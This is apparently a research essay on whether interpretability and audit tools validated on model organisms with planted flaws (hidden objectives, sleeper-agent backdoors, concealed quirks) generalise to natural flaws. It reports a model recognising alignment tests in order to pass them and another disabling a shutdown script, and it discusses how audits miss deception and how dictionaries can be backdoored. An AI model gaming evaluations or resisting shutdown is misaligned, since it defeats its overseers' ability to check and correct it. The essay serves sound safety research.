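An experiment can establish the first premise, but the second is harder to establish because the resemblance that matters depends on the tool. Anthropic gave three reasons for calling its public copy of the Haiku organism a useful testbed. Exploiting errors in reward models is a known problem in real systems, the objective extends to behaviours outside the training data, and the model withstands hostile questioning. These are good reasons to use the model to test auditors who ask it questions, but none of them concerns the model's activations, which are what a sparse autoencoder reads.

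To check the second premise for activations, a researcher would need a model whose flaw arose naturally and a way to find the traces of that flaw inside it. Finding such traces is the tool's purpose, so the argument looks circular. The problem is worse if planting a flaw creates the signal that the tool reads, because the tool would then succeed for a reason unrelated to natural flaws.

The value of a success can be put in numbers. Suppose a researcher is 30% confident that a tool works on natural flaws. Let $a$ be the chance that a working tool finds the planted flaw, and $b$ the chance that a tool that doesn't work on natural flaws finds it anyway. After a success, her confidence should be

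$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a + 0.7\,b}$$

Some invented values show how much depends on the organism:

| Organism | $a$ | $b$ | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 95% | 30% | 58% | 3% |
| Planting left an easy signal | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Planting damaged the model | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

If planting a behavior in a model leaves an easy signal, a tool's success is little evidence that it works, since almost any tool would have succeeded. If planting the behavior damages the model, both success and failure are less informative. Researchers have found signs of both problems.

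### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy the signal can be to detect. They examined 33 model organisms from four families, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had false beliefs planted through synthetic documents, six were Taboo models with a secret word, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

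The team ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens, where $j$ is the token's position and $N$ the number of samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_i)\right)$$

This average often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data, though it would contain little about cakes if training on cake recipes had changed only how the model handles cakes. When the team translated the average into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the organism and model. Adding the average to an organism's activations also made it write text like its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism trained to express a love of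 cats wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had learned, with no hint about the topic. In each exchange, it could send one prompt to both the organism and the original model.

| What the agent had | Exchanges allowed | Found the general topic | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
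| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues treat this success at reading activations mainly as a warning about the organisms. Ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data, left few or no such traces. When the team compared some organisms with versions of the model from before chat training, the planted topic was still readable, so the effects of the narrow fine-tune had outweighed those of the much broader chat training.

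They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the lean by replacing the organism's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with those of the original:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{tuned}} - P\left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}\right), \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^\top}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

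This replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfitted. Fine-tuning had changed the third model so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

Mixing web text in with the 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced the problem. Adding only 4,000 web samples clearly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the general topic. But the planted beliefs also became weaker, especially in a small Llama model, so the agents may have failed partly because there was less to find.

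These results also weaken some of the evidence for dictionaries. Several of the organisms on which the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded contained planted false beliefs or a Taboo word, and a plain average of the differences can be enough for organisms like these.

### One behaviour planted in many ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied how they planted a behaviour while holding its strength constant. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

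The team used seven training recipes for each quirk. Six used transcript distillation, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without unrelated data. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. For the seventh recipe, which was meant to be more realistic, the team repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, using the public data from that stage with the quirk worked in.

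They made 61 organisms, adjusting the learning rate and amount of data until those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "students", clean models that learned a quirk by imitating the replies of another model, the teacher. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, and they tried to make the two show the quirk equally often.

Activation oracles, the models that answer questions about activations, then tried to identify the quirks from prompts that did not bring them out:

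| How the organism got its quirk | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| DPO within the normal training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating any directly trained organism | 16.3% |
| Imitating one trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Imitating one trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating one trained with DPO | 5.6% |

A developer testing an oracle could therefore report very different success rates depending on how the organisms were trained, even if they show the behaviour equally often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual fine-tuning data makes the organism easy to read. A student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may learn the quirk without that style.

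Adding unrelated data did not reliably help here. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, it lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. This seems to conflict with the earlier dilution result, but in that study the planted beliefs weakened as the team added web text. Much of the apparent benefit may disappear when the behaviour is equally strong with and without the added data. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies also used different tools and organisms.

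Which recipe was easiest to read depended on the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. The submarine quirk usually became harder to read when its training data was generated anew, even at the same frequency. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though the team checked this only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to read anyway.

Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. This is discouraging, but it does not show how the autoencoders' success depends on the recipe. The study also covers only small models with harmless quirks.

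A tool's success can depend on how the model organism was trained. In AuditBench, the best prompting tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents than on those trained on transcripts. Tests of backdoor removal are also sensitive to training details. In the Llama replication of the sleeper agents, using a different optimiser was enough to make one backdoor survive.

### When a tool fails on an easy organism

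If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that fails on planted flaws should do no better on natural ones. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Pando* to defend artificial tests. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. Each prompt listed ten attributes, such as the car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depended on one to four of them.

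A language model acting as the investigator saw ten of the organism's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to infer the rule and predict decisions on new inputs. The benchmark guards against what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder, where a tool seems to reveal something that the auditor could have learned by asking the organism. A third of the organisms learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite the wrong attributes.

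The tool can add only what the investigator could not get elsewhere. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the decision on a new input $X$. The most that the tool can add to the best achievable accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$, the conditional mutual information, measures what the tool's output adds about the decision once everything else is known. A tool that merely repeats the model's explanation adds nothing.

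| Extra information | Correct explanations | No explanation | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute affected the decision. Only gradient-based methods helped consistently on models that gave no explanations, and they helped only a little. A simple program written with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees scored 77.1% on these models without using their internals.

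The other tools mostly showed which attributes were in the prompt and gave little information about which ones decided the answer. Scores based on sparse autoencoder latents identified the attributes in the rule no better than chance, while gradient scores had an AUROC above 0.79. The programming latent in AuditBench had the same limitation, since it showed the subject but not what the model did with it.

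Zhong and colleagues conclude that their negative results set a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. That conclusion holds only if planting a rule never makes it harder to read.

### Damaged organisms

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found evidence that it can. They argue that researchers should check more than whether the planted behaviour appears:

- **Behaviour.** The organism should show the behaviour in the intended cases and not in others.
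- **Ability.** It should know as much and converse as well as the original model.
- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning and its activations should not give it away on unrelated inputs.

To score the naturalness of written reasoning, they ask a judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem came from the organism or the original. If the judge is right on a share $d$ of cases, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\; 2(1-d)\right)$$

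The score is 1 when the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right.

They applied these checks to 80 *Pando* organisms that had learned no explanation. The organisms' conversation quality averaged 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning scored only 0.47 for naturalness. One organism, which had learned to answer with a single word, gave no reason when prompted for one. Retraining the organisms with DPO repaired much of this damage, and the logit lens tended to improve most in the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most.

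*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how well the logit lens turned activations into tokens that revealed an organism's quirk. In 19 of the paper's organisms, the lens's success correlated at +0.76 with the organism's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The lens tended to work better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge.

A tool could fail here because training had damaged the model organism, so its failure would be weak evidence about how it performs on undamaged models. The work on activation differences had the opposite problem, because training made flaws too easy to find and a tool's success was therefore weak evidence that it works. Discounting every success can't correct for both problems.

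The evidence for this second problem is weaker. It comes from only nineteen organisms, with three quirks and a handful of recipes among them, and either the quirk or the recipe could affect both knowledge and readability. The direction of the correlation also varied in a new set of organisms that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to have demographic biases in medical decisions. Among models biased by a patient's race, J-lens revealed more about those with better medical accuracy (correlation +0.49), but among models biased by gender, it revealed less about those with better conversation quality (−0.40).

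The reanalysis of *Pando* does not show that sparse autoencoders would have worked on undamaged models, because the link it reports is with the logit lens. In the medical audits, how much a sparse autoencoder helped depended on the bias. The sparse autoencoder, J-lens and honesty steering all helped the auditor with racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor do worse on age bias.

A model organism can score well on a capability benchmark and still be impaired in other ways. Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested several published organisms in *your model organisms might be fried*. Most still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from, and almost all had less consistent preferences.

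Some model organisms also leaked their training data. The team collected 18,584 replies from AuditBench models based on Qwen 14B and trained on documents, and about 15% mentioned the fictional assistant or company from those documents. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% did so when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. About half of those stated the hidden quirk as if it were an established fact, so an auditor could find it by accident.

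One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results came from Llama models, and that the Qwen models probably had trouble with written reasoning because they were trained without it. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because nobody had meant these organisms to be normal assistants. He agreed that the quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for testing audits, which matters more than the damage when judging audit tools.

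Planted behaviour can also be too fragile. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li studied the organisms that follow a secret instruction written in Base64. They warn that audit methods that fine-tune a model may accidentally erase its deceptive behaviour. An auditor might then believe the method had made the model honest.

Researchers disagree about how to avoid these side effects. The study of activation differences recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the organism's reasoning easier to recognise, partly because the model copied the formatting of that data. Mixing was also unnecessary for their medical organisms, whose activations revealed almost nothing without it.

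They recommend DPO instead, followed by averaging the organism's weights with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{orig}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

Lowering $q$ restores the model's ability but eventually removes the behaviour. In one organism with an age bias, the bias appeared as often at $q = 0.8$ as it did before $q$ was lowered, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count as planted.

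### How far better organisms help

Testing each tool on many recipes, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, would expose a tool that depends on the side effects of one recipe. It would also stop developers from choosing, even unintentionally, the recipe that suits their tool. But it can't show that the recipes cover the ways in which flaws arise naturally. Tan and colleagues describe an organism as a sample from the class of all models with a given flaw. If researchers can sample only one part of that class, more samples won't tell them much about the rest.

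*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the Haiku audit, a blind game, as a good proxy task because it tests whether investigators can understand a model without knowing the answer. Blinding prevents them from using the answer to choose the right latent or layer, but it does not make the model organism realistic. The GPT-5 agent, for example, was also blind, and it succeeded by reading traces that ordinary chat training barely leaves.

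Planting a flaw during normal post-training addresses the second premise more directly, because the model learns the flaw alongside everything else it is learning. The low oracle accuracy on these organisms suggests that the usual ways of building model organisms make some tools look better than they are. However, the researchers still chose the quirk and prepared the data, and they changed only one stage of training. They expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

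This approach is also expensive and needs an open training pipeline. Szablewski and colleagues suggest using students of DPO-trained organisms as a cheaper alternative, because these students are at least as hard to read. That makes them useful hard cases, but it does not make them realistic, since a natural flaw could be easier to find than a student's quirk.

In *A Pragmatic Vision*, DeepMind's team does not count model organisms among the settings where open-ended exploration is likely to find things that generalise, because a researcher may end up studying oddities of the organism. The team still accepts them for projects with a convincing goal and a good test. This seems reasonable, because testing a tool on an organism can show that it detects a specified kind of signal, even if nobody knows how often natural flaws produce that signal.

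### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Several teams have tested tools on behaviour that no researcher had planted. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

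This is good evidence that reading and changing activations can help in a real audit. The 8% is a rough estimate, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have changed other behaviour too. The result doesn't favour sparse autoencoders in particular, since they did no better than simple steering vectors.

DeepMind's team needed no such tools to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused because it could not both finish its tasks and allow the shutdown. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

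Individual cases can't show how often a tool helps. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds and explains unexpected behaviour on a large scale:

1. It collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A language model reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still appears.
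4. A separate judge checks how well the results support the agent's explanation.

For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the mistake.

The team then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the effect of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

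None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This was true for both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight without finding an improvement.

Auditors have used all three kinds of tool successfully on planted flaws, so the result is a serious challenge to the validation argument. But the task differed as well as the origin of the behaviour. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Opus already knew the behaviour here and had to judge what caused it. The tools usually showed both the behaviour and the concept that the edit would change, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did matter.

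Sparse autoencoders had failed in a similar way on *Pando*, where the rules were planted, so the natural origin of these behaviours can't fully explain the failure. Running the same prediction task on planted and unplanned behaviour in the same models would help to separate the effect of origin from other causes. Karvonen and colleagues also barred tools that change activations, because such a tool could approximate the edit. Their result therefore does not conflict with the success on Sonnet 4.5.

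Linear probes did better on dishonesty that developers had trained into their own products. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the relevant knowledge. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

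Probes trained on unrelated examples of truthfulness detected the false answers about as well as the censored model did when prompted to classify its own replies. The prompted model was nearly as accurate as an uncensored model, so the probes' main advantage was that they needed less compute. The probes still transferred to models that nobody had built to test a probe. They may have done better than the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on incorrect programs because the censored models encode the facts that their answers deny.

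The censored models can also be used to check AuditBench's results. The best tool in AuditBench was having the model continue plain text without the chat format, and this was also among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers from the censored Qwen models. The strongest methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model, although none eliminated false answers. At least one result from planted flaws therefore held up on models that were not built as test cases. But the developers had trained these models to censor, so their behaviour is closer to a planted flaw than to a goal that emerged unintentionally.

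## Released models, dictionaries and code

Casademunt and colleagues could test probes on the censored Qwen models because the developer publishes the weights. Most of the reuse described so far also depended on something another group had made public.

### What another group needs

A backdoor is the easiest of the three tools to pass on. Anyone with an open model can plant one from a description of the recipe, as several teams did when they copied Anthropic's sleeper agents. A linear probe needs the model's weights, since nobody can record activations without them, but fitting the probe is quick. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's defection probe this way for open models. An audit with a sparse autoencoder needs much more:

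| What a group needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Recording activations |
| A trained dictionary for that model and layer | Turning the activations into latents |
| Descriptions of the latents, or texts that activate them | Working out what an active latent means |
| A planted model with a known answer | Checking whether the audit succeeded |
| The planted model's training data | Running controls, or planting the same flaw in another model |
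| Code | Reproducing details that papers leave out |

Releasing code matters because small details can change a result. The Apollo probe's developers released their code, which allowed Cooney and colleagues to trace one of the probe's detection rates to a loose threshold.

### What a set of dictionaries costs

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give enough detail for an estimate. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one training step for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds and covered 4,096 tokens. Training on 8 billion tokens therefore took

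$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045\ \text{s} \approx 88{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 24\ \text{hours}$$

Training one dictionary of this size takes about 195 chip-hours, or about $390 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The team trained dictionaries of this size at three positions in each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Training one for each of those 126 positions would take about 24,600 chip-hours and cost about $49,000 at the same price.

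Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computing power that trained OpenAI's GPT-3. This total includes training dictionaries for several models at different levels of sparsity, as well as generating the activations. Storage is also an obstacle. The activations from one location in the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Even so, keeping activations for weeks is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

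A small research group could therefore train one dictionary but probably not a full set. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its own dictionaries for selected layers of two small Qwen3 models, using a public library's default settings.

### The main releases

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the different levels of sparsity. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. For the chat models, they started from the base model's dictionaries and trained them further on the chat models' replies to public collections of user prompts. The release also includes crosscoders that cover four layers at once. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project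 stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Later studies that use the release include *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

The Qwen Team released its own set of dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The set covers seven models but neither of the two for which the chain-of-thought study had trained dictionaries. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3. These dictionaries were trained on public text so that others could reproduce them.

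| Release | Models | Coverage | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Every layer of the two smaller models, three layers of the largest | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, 256 dictionaries | Public |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | One layer | Public chat conversations |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer | Proprietary, plus replies to public prompts |
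| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, residual stream only | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Residual stream and the outputs of each layer's two parts | Public |

Goodfire's dictionary covers the largest model in the table, but only at layer 50. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, and removed "toxic" latents before the release. It reported removing about 3.5% of the latents, including some that never activated, and about 30% from its smaller dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Safety researchers can ask for the missing latents, but an auditor who uses the public file might wrongly conclude that the model has no latent for such a subject.

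### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Decode Research's *SAELens* is a code library for training, loading and analysing sparse autoencoders. With a few lines of code, users can download a named dictionary and apply it to a model's activations. They can also write a converter for dictionaries made with other software. The dictionaries work with any model in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, as long as the activations have the right dimensions.

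Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a public database of latents, their descriptions and the texts that activate them, along with free tools for testing and steering models without needing your own processors. Neuronpedia began partly as a game, which collected more than 10,000 explanations from players, but dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on serving researchers. It also hosts a front end for the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The software traces some of the steps that lead an open model to an output.

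Goodfire had offered descriptions of its latents through its own software. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added automatically generated descriptions of those latents to its site, together with a running copy of Llama 3.3 70B. It also rewrote many of the Gemma Scope descriptions using newer language models. Two studies can therefore use different descriptions of the same latent, so each should record which version it used.

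### Planted models

Anthropic built its sleeper agents on Claude models, whose weights are not public. Other groups use replicas built on open models, including the Llama replicas used to test backdoor removal and the replicas on which Microsoft tested its scanner. The Llama results showed that a replica may not behave like the original.

Public collections of model organisms now offer more variety. Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 AuditBench models with their training data and investigator agent, plus versions built on Qwen 3 14B. Szablewski and colleagues released model organisms that show the same quirk after different kinds of training.

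The Haiku model from the blind audit is also closed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public counterpart:

| | Original | Public replication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Documents about the biases | Each began with a tag | Same documents, no tag |
| Training to exploit the biases | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
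| Training to hide the objective | Reinforcement learning | More DPO |
| Completions of an unfinished sentence that revealed the biases | 11.4% | Close to zero |

Reinforcement learning needs infrastructure that many outside groups lack. For the DPO stage, the team sampled several replies to each prompt, using instructions that encouraged the behaviour to different degrees. It scored the replies by how many biases they exploited, then trained the model to prefer the top two to the bottom two. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies generalised less well to held-out biases.

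The last row of the table shows that an audit method can work on the original model, Haiku, but fail on the public replication. A tool's score on the replication therefore can't replace its score on Haiku.

The team also ran Goodfire's dictionary on the replication and read the 20 latents most active on the token that introduces the assistant. One of them was also active on the planted documents and where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The dictionary was not trained on those documents, so a latent can respond to a planted objective even if its dictionary was never trained on a description of that objective. But in the original Llama, the latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes to machine learning. An auditor who relied on a description of the latent written for the original model might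 have ignored it.

### Two studies built on these releases

AuditBench's sparse autoencoder tool relied on a dictionary released by Goodfire. The dictionary covers only layer 50, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to read latents there, although they used layer 40 for steering and activation oracles. The tool gave the investigator little help, but it is unclear from this experiment whether a dictionary for another layer would have done better. The team also had to add several stages of filtering, which they developed on 12 of the models, before an investigator could use the output.

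An independent researcher combined the same dictionary with the public auditing-game model in a study posted on the forum LessWrong. The model's training data included 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The study had four steps:

1. Run each final reply through the model and record the activations at layer 50.
2. Average them over the tokens of the reply.
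3. Use Goodfire's dictionary to turn the average into 65,536 latent activities.
4. Test each latent for a difference between concealing and confessing replies.

With so many tests, some latents will differ by chance. The researcher therefore divided the usual significance threshold by the number of latents:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

Forty-three latents passed. The whole analysis took 30 to 40 minutes on one rented processor, far less compute than training the model and the dictionary would have taken.

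The number 43 needs checking. One of the five latents listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, above the threshold. The write-up also describes a test for paired data, but the published code runs one for independent groups.

It is also unclear what the latents detect. One was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question followed by evasion. A word-counting classifier might therefore separate the replies equally well, but the study did not include that baseline. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation.

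Of the four latents reported, one distinguished the replies only in the trained model, two did so more strongly in the trained model than in the original Llama, and one did so more strongly in the original. Training therefore seems to have contributed to some of the differences, but the wording of the replies alone can produce others.

The code gives the model each reply without the prompt, so the activations differ from those it would have while answering. The pairs also came from the data used to train the model to conceal. The researcher did not test whether changing a latent changes the behaviour and makes no causal claim, so the result is a list of candidate latents for further tests.

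### The costs of sharing

Shared materials make studies easier to compare but also less independent. The AuditBench result, the latent found in the auditing-game replication and the list of 43 all depend on Goodfire's dictionary, so a gap in it could affect all three. The original tests of the Apollo probe and some of the work on removing sleeper agents also used Llama 3.3 70B, so agreement between these studies may partly reflect peculiarities of that model.

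AuditBench did not remove flaws that Llama already had, so an investigator could report a real flaw and still fail because it wasn't the planted one.

A dictionary fits the activations of one layer in one model. It can often still be used after the model is fine-tuned, which is why Goodfire's dictionary worked on the planted models and why the Gemma team could adapt base dictionaries for chat. A new family of models needs a new set of dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 came 16 months after Gemma Scope, and the DeepMind team said in a forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, that the teaching materials of ARENA, a training programme, would switch to the newer set. To carry an old finding over to a new set, researchers must find the corresponding latent again, if there is one.

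The strongest models are closed, so outside researchers can't fit a probe or a dictionary to them. The public sets described here cover models of up to 35 billion parameters, except for Goodfire's, which covers a single layer of a larger model. Outside researchers have to repeat findings from closed models on smaller open ones. For example, Neuronpedia hosts Arditi and Chen's reproduction, in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, of OpenAI's work on misaligned personas.

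Sharing also creates a security risk. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that someone can tamper with a dictionary so that it changes the behaviour of a model that runs with it.

### Whether availability explains reuse

There is some indirect evidence that groups choose tools partly because they are available. DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after it had deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders. In the announcement, the team repeated that this research was no longer a priority but hoped the dictionaries would be useful to others. Because the dictionaries are expensive to produce but free to use, other groups have a reason to try them even if a simpler method might work better.

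AuditBench's use of layer 50 is more specific evidence, because the available dictionary determined which layer the team could examine. Neuronpedia said it added Goodfire's dictionary "by popular demand", which shows that researchers wanted easier access to it but doesn't explain why they chose it.

Other evidence suggests that release does not fully explain why methods are reused. The chain-of-thought study trained its own dictionaries, so its researchers considered the method worth the effort. Linear probes spread without any comparable release because they are easy to train. The effort a method requires may therefore matter more than release itself, since a public dictionary makes the dictionary method nearly as easy to try as a probe.

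To test whether releasing dictionaries increases the use of sparse autoencoders, researchers could compare similar models with and without public dictionaries and count how many studies use sparse autoencoders on each, including studies that trained their own. This would be a better test than counting downloads or citations, because developers are more likely to release tools that they think are promising.
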